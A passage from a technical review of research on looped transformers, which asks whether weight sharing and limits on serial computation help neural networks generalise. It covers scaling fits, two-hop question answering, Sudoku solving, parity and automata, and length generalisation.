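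*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) gives figures for an ordinary 20-layer transformer with 1.14 billion weights and for two versions that reuse layers. Running the middle 16 layers eight times gives 132 layer applications with almost the same number of weights, but takes 6.4 times the computation per token. Replacing those 16 layers with a two-layer block that runs eight times keeps the 20 layer applications and nearly the same computation, but reduces the weights to 350 million.

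### What a repeated layer is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 language models to measure how much worse a model gets when repeated layers replace distinct ones. Every model applies 20 layers, counting repeats. The first two and the last two run once, and the 16 in between are either all distinct or a smaller block that repeats.

| Times the block runs | Layers in the block | Weights at a width of 640 | Extra loss at equal training compute |
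|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 98.3 million | – |
| 2 | 8 | 59.8 million | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 40.2 million | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 30.3 million | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The last column compares the designs' losses on new text, each at its best width. These gaps correspond to a perplexity 3% to 13% higher. In a larger test with about 20 times as much compute, a model that ran its block four times still had a loss 0.061 higher.

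They then fitted one formula to all the models:

loss = *E* + *A* / (*N*<sub>once</sub> + *r*<sup>φ</sup> *N*<sub>rec</sub>)<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>.

- *E*, about 1.57, is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.
- The middle term is the loss from having too few weights. *N*<sub>once</sub> counts the weights in layers that run once, *N*<sub>rec</sub> counts those in the repeated block, and *r* is the number of times the block runs.
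- The last term is the loss from having too little training text, where *D* is the number of tokens.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the fit determines.

The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps. It would be 0 if running the block again added nothing, and 1 if each repeat helped as much as a new block of the same size. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so a block that runs four times counts as 4<sup>0.46</sup>, or about 1.89, blocks.

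For example, an ordinary model with 1 billion weights has 20 layers of 50 million each. The looped version runs four layers once and a block of four other layers four times, so it has 8 distinct layers and about 410 million weights, including a small extra layer that feeds the input back in. The four layers that run once count as 4, and the four repeated ones count as 4 × 1.89, or about 7.6. The total is 11.6 layers, so the looped model does as well as an ordinary model with 580 million weights, but it takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

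This exponent doesn't measure the value of extra serial steps, because the ordinary 580-million-weight model also has 20 layers. The looped model does better than an ordinary model with 410 million weights because it is about 1.6 times as wide and does more computation in each layer. Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 and 24 layer applications, again comparing models of equal depth, and got an exponent of 0.47 across all three depths.

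The exponent also depends on how the model is built and trained. It fell to 0.38 when training adjusted the weights using only the last half of the loops, and rose to 0.65 when the model carried two parallel streams of information from one loop to the next. *DeepLoop* (2026) points out that a shared weight receives a correction from every loop, and that if the corrections point in the same direction, their total can be *r* times as large as for an unshared weight. Looped models might therefore do worse just because they need different training settings. Schwethelm and colleagues checked for this and found that the same learning rate was close to the best for all four designs.

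Sharing weights between layers may hurt performance partly because it removes small differences between them. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes a method that converts an ordinary trained model into a looped one and adds a small correction for each pass. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), this recovers most of the original model's performance.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a looped model did better than an ordinary one given the same training time. The looped model has 20 billion weights and runs each of its 27 layers twice, while the ordinary model has 30 billion weights and 48 layers. The looped model overtook the ordinary one on the average of eight benchmarks after about 600 billion tokens of training.

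However, the looped model did about 1.42 times as much computation per token. It took no longer to train because it needed less memory, which let the hardware process larger batches. It was also wider and applied 54 layers instead of 48. Engineers may find this trade-off worthwhile, but the comparison doesn't show whether the extra steps, the extra width or the weight sharing caused the improvement.

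### Stored facts and reasoning

Repeating a layer doesn't seem to let a network store more facts. *Tying the Loop* describes experiments with Ouro, a family of looped language models, in which looped and ordinary models both memorised about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the ordinary model with 1 billion weights could store about 2 billion bits, and its looped version, with 410 million weights, could store about 820 million. This fits the counting argument, in which depth makes no difference.

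In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied how many loops a model takes to recall a fact. They trained small models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people, then tried to read each person's birth city, employer and other details from the model's internal state after every loop.

| People | Loops needed, 4-loop model | Loops needed, 8-loop model |
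|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The table gives the point by which 95% of the information readable at the end had become readable. On its own, each column suggests that recalling facts from a larger store takes more serial steps. But the 8-loop models took nearly twice as many loops as the 4-loop ones to recall the same facts. When Massoli and colleagues trained models to give the right answer after every loop, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

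These results count against the preference claim, at least for recalling facts. The models could have finished in one loop, but training only on the final answer led them to spread the work over the available loops. Csordás and colleagues found a comparable pattern in ordinary language models, where a larger model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers.

Reasoning seems to suffer less than memory when a model has fewer distinct weights. The best-known evidence is from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025), which compared a block of *k* layers run *L* times with two ordinary models, one with *k* layers and the same number of weights, and one with *kL* layers and the same serial depth. *Tying the Loop* reports that the looped model, with only 1/*L* of the deeper model's weights, came close to it on reasoning tasks.

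Looping did less well at predicting text. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (Sirivella, Newaz and Melo, 2026) reports that looping closed only a third to a half of the perplexity gap between the shallow and deep models. Schwethelm and colleagues report that the looped models did worse than models of equal compute on questions about stored knowledge, but matched or beat them on reasoning. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as a stronger inductive bias towards reasoning in exchange for worse memorisation and perplexity.

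The comparison with the deeper model tests the effect of weight sharing, because both models apply the same number of layers. Serial steps differ in the comparison with the shallow model, but so does the compute they require. Saunshi and colleagues also proposed a penalty that encourages some layers of an ordinary model to have similar weights. According to Kohli and colleagues, this improved the balance between reasoning and recall. The model keeps all its layers and weights, so the improvement suggests that similarity between layers is enough by itself to help reasoning.

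Later evidence for an advantage in reasoning is weaker. Schwethelm and colleagues tested their own models on arithmetic word problems and simple reasoning puzzles, some from earlier work by Saunshi's group, and found no differences larger than the variation between training runs. The ordinary models were consistently best on factual questions. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) does report that, in models with about 200 million weights, looping improved mathematics but did little for commonsense questions. For mathematics, though, it measured how well the models predicted the text of answers, not how often their answers were correct.

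### Two-hop questions

Kohli and colleagues found a task on which models with shared weights succeed and models without them fail completely. The task is to answer two-hop questions, which combine two facts. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed it and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, without writing down the first answer.

The training data described an invented world with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. It included every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-hop questions that left out 5% of the facts. The hardest test asked the models to combine two facts from this 5%, so they had learned both facts but had never combined either with another.

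The looped models had a block of four layers, which ran 1, 2, 4 or 8 times.

- With one pass, which makes it an ordinary four-layer model, the model failed completely on the unseen combinations.
- With two passes it learned to answer them, after about 7,000 passes through the training data.
- With four passes it needed only about 2,000, and it also learned faster in hours of training time.

An ordinary eight-layer model has the same serial depth and compute as the four-layer block run twice, but twice as many distinct layers. It never answered an unseen combination correctly, no matter how long it trained.

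The explanation lies in where an ordinary transformer stores its facts. It looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later layers, so a fact that answers the second half of a question has to be available in the later layers. Training on questions that use a fact as the second hop encourages the model to store a copy there. Facts in the 5% only appear alone in training, so nothing encourages the model to store them in the later layers as well. A looped model doesn't need a second copy, because the layers that recall a fact on the first pass run again on the second.

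Kohli and colleagues checked this by reading the models' intermediate states. On unseen combinations, the eight-layer model found the linking entity (John Lennon, in the example), but only from about the seventh layer, which was too late to look up the second fact. The correct answer never appeared in its later layers. In the looped model, the first pass found the linking entity and the second pass used it.

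The eight-layer model could have computed the same function as the looped one if its last four layers had the same weights as its first four, but training didn't find those weights. Weight sharing therefore helped by excluding functions, as a depth limit is supposed to do. It did this by restricting the weights, and the number of serial steps stayed the same.

The looped model first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about familiar combinations of facts, and began to answer questions about unseen combinations only after its accuracy on the familiar ones was nearly perfect. A shorter experiment would not have shown the difference between the two designs. The task is also far simpler than language, since each entity and relation has its own token and the questions never vary in wording.

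### More loops, and too many

In another set of experiments, Kohli and colleagues varied the number of loops and kept the number of distinct weights fixed. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, each a permutation of the entities, so answering a question with *k* hops means following one entity through *k* permutations. Training started with short questions and added a hop whenever the model reached 95% accuracy.

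Models trained with more loops could generally learn longer questions. They could also answer questions longer than any in training, but only if they ran more loops at test time. Two models had the same number of weights and were trained on the same questions, of up to 12 hops. The one trained with 6 loops could handle 14 hops, and the one trained with 8 loops could handle 19. Here extra serial steps in training improved generalisation, although they also used more compute. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers did worse than looped models of the same serial depth and did not generalise to longer questions.

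Massoli and colleagues examined Kohli's trained models to see whether the loops work as serial steps. The entities along the chain became readable in order as the loops proceeded. When they replaced one entity's internal representation with another's, the later entities and the final answer changed to match.

Models did far better in an earlier version of the experiment because they had learned to look only at the last few relations. Those trained on up to 40 hops still had high accuracy at 80. The relations in that version were not permutations, so different starting points could lead to the same entity, and after many hops the last few relations almost determined the answer. This fits the preference claim, because the models had enough loops for a longer computation and still learned a shallow one. But they could equally have preferred whatever was easiest to learn.

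Running a looped model for too long can make its answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. In Kohli and colleagues' models, the correct answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew with more loops, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer questions. Choosing the number of loops at random for each training batch made the decline much slower.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) explains overthinking using fixed points, which are states that another loop leaves unchanged. A model can safely run for any number of loops only if it settles at a fixed point that gives the right answer.

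To see how looping can erase the input, suppose the state is a single number. If each loop halves the state, it approaches 0 wherever it starts, so the final state contains nothing about the input. If each loop halves the state and then adds the input *c*, it approaches 2*c*, which depends on the input. It settles there because half of 2*c* plus *c* is 2*c* again.

Labovich proves a version of this for networks. If a looped network receives its input only at the start, its fixed points are almost always isolated from one another, and the input can only determine which of them the network reaches. Feeding the input back in at every loop removes this restriction, and rescaling the state after each loop helps training find stable fixed points. In one test, networks trained to compute running totals for strings of 32 bits had to do the same for strings of 512, and those that received the input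 only once never succeeded.

Feeding the input back in did not solve the problem in Kohli and colleagues' task. Schwethelm and colleagues note that looped language models in earlier work gained little or nothing from running more loops than they were trained with.

Overthinking doesn't show that a limit on serial steps helps generalisation, because the extra loops are added after training and the model has never learned to use them. When Kohli and colleagues increased the number of loops in training instead, the models generalised further.

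### Tiny networks on hard Sudoku

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) found that a two-layer network solved more Sudoku puzzles than a four-layer one. The puzzles came from Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 training puzzles, each with 1,000 reshuffled copies, and about 423,000 test puzzles. Both networks ran in loops and had about the same serial depth, so the result doesn't show that shallow networks generalise better.

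The design, called the Tiny Recursive Model, keeps a current answer and a separate working state. The two-layer network updates the working state six times and then the answer once, which takes 14 layer applications. It does this three times per round, for 42 layer applications per round, and runs up to 16 rounds. The four-layer version makes fewer updates, so its total is 48 per round.

| Version | Weights | Layer applications per round | Puzzles solved |
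|---|---|---|---|
| One two-layer network | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| Separate two-layer networks for the two kinds of update | 10 million | 42 | 82.4% |
| One four-layer network | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |

The rise from 79.5% to 87.4% came with half as many weights and only 12% fewer serial steps. The version with separate networks is a better control because it has exactly the same serial depth as the best version. Doubling the number of distinct weights lowered its score by 5 percentage points. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the smaller network overfits less but has no theory to explain it.

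The same paper also varied the number of updates while keeping the two-layer network and its 5 million weights.

| Layer applications per round | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 7 | 63.2% |
| 12 | 73.7% |
| 20 | 81.9% |
| 42 | 87.4% |
| 72 | 84.2% |
| 84 | 85.8% |

This is one of the most direct tests of serial depth, because the number of weights stays the same. The model solved many more puzzles with more steps, up to 42 applications. Beyond that, accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points, which gives slight support to the claim that a limit can help. The longer runs may also have been harder to train, since each training step calculates corrections only for the last of the repeated cycles.

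The arrangement of the loop can matter more than the number of serial steps or distinct weights. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merged the original model's answer and working state into one. The simplest version solved over 99% of the training puzzles but only 52% to 57% of the test puzzles by the end of training, so few weights and many loops are not enough to prevent overfitting. The paper then made parts of the state change slowly and read the answer only from those parts. With the same number of weights and network calls as the original, this design solved 3.8 percentage points more of the test puzzles than the paper's best run of the original, which reached 88.3%.

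### Code generation favours more weights

Sirivella and colleagues adapted the Tiny Recursive Model to write short Python programs and compared it with two ordinary transformers, one with the same number of weights and one with the same serial depth. All three trained for 40 passes over the same 38,119 examples.

| Model | Weights outside the vocabulary tables | Layer applications | Best loss on new examples | Gap between training and new examples after 40 passes |
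|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 layers | 2.1 million | 2 | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| Looped, 2 layers | 2.1 million | 20 | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary, 20 layers | 21 million | 20 | 1.15 | 1.04 |

The ordinary 20-layer model reached the lowest loss, and a language model that graded the programs also scored it highest. Its loss on new examples was lowest after about 20 passes through the training data and then rose to 1.45, while the looped model's stayed fairly steady. Comparing only the final versions would therefore have made the looped model look better. Sharing weights reduced overfitting, but stopping the larger model's training at the right time gave a better result.

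At the same number of weights, looping closed about 45% of the gap in loss between the two ordinary models. This suggests that the extra serial steps helped, but the looped model was also trained differently, with three rounds of correction for each example. Each of its training steps took about 175 times as long as one for the ordinary two-layer model.

The difference from Sudoku probably comes from the task. Every step of a Sudoku solution applies the same few rules, so a small set of weights can be reused throughout. A model that writes code has to know many functions and conventions, and more distinct weights give it more room to store them. The Sudoku study also used only 1,000 original puzzles, so its larger networks were more likely to overfit.

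### Which results are about serial depth?

Many of the most striking results compare networks with equal or nearly equal serial depth, so they are evidence about weight sharing and don't show whether fewer serial steps would help. These include the loss gaps between Schwethelm and colleagues' models, the ordinary eight-layer model's failure on two-hop questions, the success of the two-layer Sudoku network and the lower loss of the 20-layer code model. Sharing helped when a network had to reuse the same facts or rules at several steps, and did harm when the network had to store a wide variety of information.

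Tests that changed the number of loops but not the number of distinct weights give evidence about serial depth. Training with more loops led to longer chains of correct reasoning, faster learning of two-hop questions and, up to a point, more solved Sudoku puzzles. These results count against the claim that limiting serial computation helps generalisation for tasks that need several dependent steps. But each extra loop also added computation, so the tests don't show that the same amount of extra computation in parallel would have helped less.

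## Does a shallow solution still work on longer or deeper problems?

A depth limit may help only if the rule behind the data takes few serial steps, and may do harm if the rule takes many. Longer and deeper problems are a good test because a network may have learned a shortcut that fails only on them, like a rule that solves easy Sudoku puzzles but not hard ones. Out-of-distribution generalisation means accuracy on inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

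### Counting ones instead of flipping a bit

A network can find the parity of a string of bits serially, by flipping a stored bit each time it reads a 1, or in parallel, by counting the 1s and looking up whether the count is odd.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice for automata, the machines with a fixed number of states (two for parity) that recognise regular languages. A shortcut is a network that finds the automaton's states for a string of *T* symbols with a number of layers that grows more slowly than *T*. Every automaton has a shortcut with on the order of log *T* layers, which combines the state changes in pairs, as with permutations. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with *T* at all, because they break down into counters that wrap round to zero and memory cells that hold the last value written,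 and a single transformer layer can simulate either part.

Transformers also learn shortcuts through ordinary training. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs with enough layers had over 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The networks were trained on at most a million strings, far too few to memorise the task, so the shallow solutions did generalise to such strings.

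The parity networks had trained on strings in which about half the bits were ones, and their accuracy fell as the proportion of ones moved away from a half, even though the strings were no longer than before. The networks counted the ones and learned which counts were odd, but only for counts that appeared in training. A string of 100 random bits has about 50 ones, and even among a million such strings the number rarely exceeds 75, so training gives a network no evidence about a count of 90. Liu, Ash and colleagues sorted the test strings by their number of ones and found that the networks failed on counts that were missing from training.

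The networks also failed on longer strings. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory after every symbol, kept perfect accuracy in all these tests. The serial rule for parity has only four cases (two states and two symbols), and a few short strings contain all of them. A table that looks up parity from the number of 1s needs 101 entries for 100 bits, and one more for each extra bit.

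The parity networks failed because the shallow method depends on facts that the training data didn't contain. A shortage of layers didn't cause the failure, since counting takes the same few steps at any length. This complicates the idea that a depth limit helps when the true rule is parallel, because parity has a correct parallel rule that a network can't fully infer from short strings.

### How much data it takes to track a state

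The shallow method also takes a lot of training to learn, even for strings like those in the training set. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much by training networks to add lists of whole numbers and give the remainder after division by *m*. With *m* = 2, this is parity. "Induction bias" here means a tendency to update a state one step at a time, and is named after the induction step of a mathematical proof.

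For each task they searched for the smallest training set, up to 16 million lists, with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. The whole study took over 200,000 training runs. The table shows the results for parity, with strings of every length from 2 up to the maximum. "As it reads" means the network had to give the running total at each bit, and "afterwards" means it wrote out all the running totals after reading the whole string.

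| Network and what it learned from | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Transformer, totals as it reads | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| Transformer, totals afterwards | 36 | 198 | 744 | 1,000 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM, totals as it reads | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The transformer that saw only final answers needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings of 2 to 10 bits, while the LSTM needed 21. With running totals, two strings were enough for an LSTM to learn strings of up to 30 bits, because each string contains many examples of the same simple update.

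The LSTM has one layer and the transformer has six, but the LSTM takes more serial steps on a long string because it updates its memory at every bit. The two designs differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate serial depth. Ebrahimi and colleagues report a closer test in an appendix, where they compare transformers with two and six layers.

| Task | Lists needed, 2 layers | Lists needed, 6 layers |
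|---|---|---|
| Parity of up to 30 bits, totals as it reads | 363,800 | 11,700 |
| Parity of up to 30 bits, totals afterwards | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Sum modulo 100 of exactly 30 numbers, totals afterwards | 1,000 | 1,600 |

In the first row, the model had a single forward pass to find each running total, and the shallower model needed about 31 times as much data as the deeper one. When the model could write the totals afterwards, it could work out each one from the previous total and one more number, and the number of layers hardly mattered. In the third row, the shallower model needed less data than the deeper one.

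The conditional version of the benefit claim predicts this pattern, in which limiting serial computation hurts when one pass has a lot to compute and helps slightly when each step is shallow. But the six-layer model also has about three times as many weights in its layers as the two-layer model. The benefit was also inconsistent. For sums modulo 100 of up to five numbers, with mixed lengths, the two-layer model needed more lists (6,800) than the six-layer model (5,800).

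### When the parallel algorithm is easier to learn

Some tasks have a well-known serial algorithm and a well-known parallel one, so researchers can teach a network each of them and compare. To sort 4 3 2 1, bubble sort compares neighbouring numbers one pair at a time and makes six swaps, one after another. Odd-even transposition sort works on separate pairs simultaneously:

4 3 2 1 → 3 4 1 2 → 3 1 4 2 → 1 3 2 4 → 1 2 3 4.

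It also makes six swaps, but in four rounds. For 64 numbers it takes at most 64 rounds, while bubble sort can take about 2,000 comparisons in a row.

Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) ran this comparison with graph neural networks in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*. These networks keep a list of numbers for each item and update all the lists at once at every step, using information from the other items. The training data included the intermediate states of the algorithm as well as the answer. Training problems had 4 to 16 items, and test problems had 64. The table gives the range of scores across four network designs, with each score averaged over three runs.

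| Task | Serial algorithm | Parallel algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a number's place in a sorted list | 3% to 80% | 100% |
| Sorting | 29% to 58% | 34% to 78% |
| Finding groups of points that can all reach one another | 26% to 35% | 41% to 82% |

All four designs did better with the parallel algorithm on all three tasks, when tested on problems four times as large as the largest in training. This is some of the best evidence that limits on serial computation can help networks generalise. A shorter chain of steps gives errors fewer chances to build up. With a serial algorithm, the network also has to learn to keep each item's information unchanged during the steps that don't involve that item.

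However, Engelmayer and colleagues did not limit the depth of any network, and the algorithm they taught determined how many steps the network took. The algorithms also differed in more than depth. For the third task, the serial algorithm uses depth-first search, which is hard for such networks to learn, while the parallel one uses breadth-first search, which is easy for them to learn. The sorting scores varied a lot between runs, and with much smaller networks, one of the four designs sorted better after learning bubble sort. Engelmayer and colleagues also note that efficient use of the network is only loosely related to accuracy.

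### Matching the network to the algorithm

A possible reason for these results is that a network learns an algorithm easily if each of its parts has to learn only one simple step. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this algorithmic alignment. They treat a network as *n* modules, assign a piece of the algorithm to each, and define

*M* = *n* × (the number of examples needed to learn the hardest piece).

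A smaller *M* means better alignment. Suppose a task takes eight serial steps, and a module needs 500 examples to learn one step. A network with eight modules has *M* = 4,000. In a network with two modules, each module must learn four steps. If that takes 20,000 examples per module, *M* is 40,000. If the task takes only two steps, the two-module network has *M* = 1,000, while the eight-module network still has *M* = 4,000 because *n* is still eight. Under this definition, a network therefore aligns better when it has about as many serial modules as the algorithm has steps.

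Xu and colleagues prove that *M* examples are enough, up to constants in the error and the probability of failure. The theorem assumes that the modules train one after another and that each has the correct intermediate answers as labels, which ordinary training doesn't provide. *M* is also only an upper bound on the data needed, so a larger *M* doesn't prove that a network learns more slowly.

Xu and colleagues' experiments give more evidence that limiting serial computation harms generalisation than that it helps. In one, networks had to find the lowest-cost route to a monster in a game, while also learning the cost of each move. The standard method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeats one update seven times on these problems. Xu and colleagues tuned every network until it fitted the training set perfectly, so that test accuracy measured generalisation. Only graph networks with at least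 four rounds of updates generalised well. Test accuracy was 94% with four rounds and 95% with seven.

Four rounds can be enough because a network can search from both ends of the route at the same time. Engelmayer and colleagues say these networks learned to do this, and the shortcut worked on new problems. Limiting the networks to four rounds hardly reduced accuracy, while a tighter limit did reduce it. None of the limits improved accuracy, even though the networks with more rounds had separate weights for each round and so had more chance to overfit.

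### Short programs and longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) try to predict which tasks a transformer will still perform on longer inputs. They use RASP-L, a restricted programming language in which every instruction is easy for a transformer to carry out. Each line needs at most one layer, and programs can't contain loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

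One of their programs counts from *a* to *b*. To choose each number, it does the following:

1. Find the latest start marker and read the two numbers after it, *a* and *b*.
2. Read the latest token, *x*. If *x* is the marker that ends the question, output *a*. If *x* equals *b*, stop.
3. Otherwise, output *x* + 1.

The program does not use the length of the list, so a network that learns the program from short lists can also count through long ones. A transformer trained on lists of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through lists of 100.

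The conjecture is that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes that solution, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program. Zhou and colleagues tested it on inputs 10 tokens longer than those in training, and transformers generalised on the tasks with short programs but not on the others. According to the summary in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), they succeeded at counting, sorting, finding the most common item, and copying a list without repeats. They failed at addition, parity, and copying a list with repeats, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program.

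The conjecture concerns the length of the program, which is closer to description length than to serial depth. Two lines that don't depend on each other add to the length but could run in the same layer. A program with few lines does need few layers, but the conjecture gives the preference claim less support than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues also present it as a tool for prediction and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

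Another difficulty is that a task counts as hard if nobody has found a short program for it, and somebody might find one later. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether tasks with short programs are easy to learn. A small transformer might arrive at such a program by chance, but a large one with random weights would at first mix many computations together. It would concentrate on one only after that one reduced the error. This resembles Vaintrob and Rimsky's account of greedy training.

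### How many layers does a task need?

A related language, C-RASP, predicts the number of layers. Its programs count how many positions so far have some property, and compare the counts. A program that checks whether brackets are balanced needs two conditions. The string must contain as many left brackets as right ones, and no part of it, read from the start, may contain more right brackets than left. For the string)( the counts are:

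| Read so far | Left brackets | Right brackets | More right than left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | No |
| | 1 | 1 | No |
|) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
|)( | 2 | 2 | No |

The totals are equal, but the last column contains a "yes", so the brackets don't balance. The program has depth 2 because it first counts the brackets up to each position, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones.

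Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that a C-RASP program of depth *k* exists for a task exactly when a transformer with *k* layers can perform it. The theorem covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a width of twice the number of variables in the program, plus a constant, is enough for a transformer to implement the program.

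They also prove that each extra layer makes new tasks possible. The task is to recognise strings with a given number of alternating blocks, starting with *a*. The string *aabbba*, for example, has three blocks. A transformer with *k* layers can recognise *k* + 2 blocks but not *k* + 3. They then trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers and measured how well they generalised to other lengths.

| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that many | Accuracy with 10 layers |
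|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% | 62% |

The theory predicts the results well. Removing one necessary layer lowered accuracy in every row, while adding unnecessary layers had very little effect. For strings of three blocks, which need one layer, accuracy was 100% at every depth from 1 to 10. Accuracy dropped slightly with more layers in a few cases, such as from 99% with 8 layers to 93% with 10 on strings of nine blocks. But deeper networks did not do clearly worse on strings with few blocks, as we would expect if a depth limit helped whenever the true rule was shallow.

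The number of layers needed depends heavily on what one layer can do. These transformers had no information about position, so they couldn't directly compare each symbol with the one before it. A network that can do so only has to count the changes between *a* and *b*, which takes the same few steps for any number of blocks. Yang and colleagues prove that extra layers also add abilities in transformers with common kinds of position encoding.

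### Do written steps carry over to longer problems?

Chain of thought gives a transformer more serial steps, so we might expect it to fix failures on longer inputs. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that it greatly reduces the data needed to learn a task at the lengths used in training. To learn sums modulo 5 of up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed 1,700 training lists if it wrote the running totals after reading the whole list, and 2 million if it gave each total as it read.

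However, even with as much training data as the setup allowed, the transformers did no better than chance on lists twice as long as the longest in training, with or without written steps. An LSTM that gave running totals as it read was usually perfect at double length, but one that had to write them afterwards also failed. The second LSTM has to hold the whole list in its fixed-size memory until it starts writing.

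To find out whether the networks used the same method at every length, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (examples needed by separate networks for each length, added up) / (examples needed by one network for all lengths).

A network that learns one reusable step should have a κ well above 1, because what it learns from short lists also applies to long ones. When transformers with written steps added modulo 5, κ was 0.28, meaning that a single network needed about 3.6 times as many lists as all the separate networks together. They needed 30 lists when every list had 10 numbers, but 1,100 when the lengths varied up to 10. The transformers seem to have learned a different method for each length, with the methods interfering with one another. In general, the networks that coped with longer lists were the ones with a high κ.

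Other researchers got written steps to work at new lengths. Liu, Ash and colleagues had their transformers write out the states of an automaton and made attention favour recent tokens. The transformers then kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with an unusual proportion of ones. Zhou and colleagues redesigned the inputs and written steps for parity and addition so that a short RASP-L program could produce each token. They report the first transformers trained from scratch that generalised well to longer examples of both tasks. They also found that badly designed written steps made it harder to find the most common item than using no written steps.

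These results are consistent if writing out the steps is only part of the solution. For each running total, the model also has to find the next number in the original list, and a method that depends on the list's length will fail on longer lists. Favouring recent tokens or redesigning the format probably makes the search the same at every length. The overall computation is then serial, but the model has to learn only a shallow rule to apply in each forward pass. In that case, limiting the depth of the forward pass could be harmless or even slightly helpful, as in the comparison between two and six layers on sums modulo 100.

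### Loops beyond the training length

Looping a transformer's layers provides the extra steps without written text. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* extends RASP-L to programs that repeat a short piece of code *n* times, where *n* depends on the problem. Parity, addition and copying all have such programs. The looped transformers were trained only on final answers and ran more loops on harder problems. They generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives in the study. Letting the number of serial steps grow with the problem therefore helped on tasks known to be solvable by repeating a step.

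*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines what two kinds of looped transformer repeat on each loop. Both were trained on chains of relations, with inputs of up to 12 tokens. One was the kind that Kohli and colleagues used for questions with many hops. The other kept the current entity in one place and selected the next relation on each loop. With 15-token inputs, the researchers could still read the correct entity from this second model at every stage. When they replaced the entity with one from another example, the model applied the next relation to the replacement, which shows that it was using the earlier result as a serial algorithm would.

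The method failed on much longer chains in both models. The internal signals became less reliable with each loop, and the models rarely corrected their mistakes. A correct answer on a longer problem also doesn't prove that a model took every step, because on some tasks the models exploited the structure of the problem and didn't represent all the intermediate results.

### Failures that depth doesn't explain

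A transformer can fail on longer inputs for reasons unrelated to its number of layers. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to copy strings of 2 to 10 tokens. Although copying is a highly parallel task, an ordinary transformer failed completely on strings of 16 to 20 tokens. Encoding positions differently helped somewhat, and replacing the fixed functions inside attention and the feedforward networks with ones tuned for copying improved the results further. The tuning used strings of up to 15 tokens, which gave the tuned functions an advantage, but the number of layers stayed the same.

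In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) ask which tasks a transformer can extend to problems of any size. They say that a transformer captures a task if it learns the task up to some size *T*₀ and then needs only on the order of log(*T*/*T*₀) more examples to reach any larger size *T*. For instance, if doubling the size takes 100 extra examples, making the problem 1,024 times as large may take only 1,000.

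For infinitely wide transformers, they prove that the total work needed to solve a captured task on most inputs grows no faster than about *T*³. With an extra assumption about how closely finite networks match infinite ones, the bound falls to about *T*². The result concerns training as well as architecture, because an infinitely wide transformer can approximate any function.

This limit is on total work, so it doesn't show whether training favours fewer serial steps. Evaluating a circuit of *T* gates takes only about *T* operations, which is within the limit even if each gate needs the output of the one before it. A task that really requires checking every group of three items takes about *T*³ operations and exceeds the lower limit, although all the checks could run at the same time.

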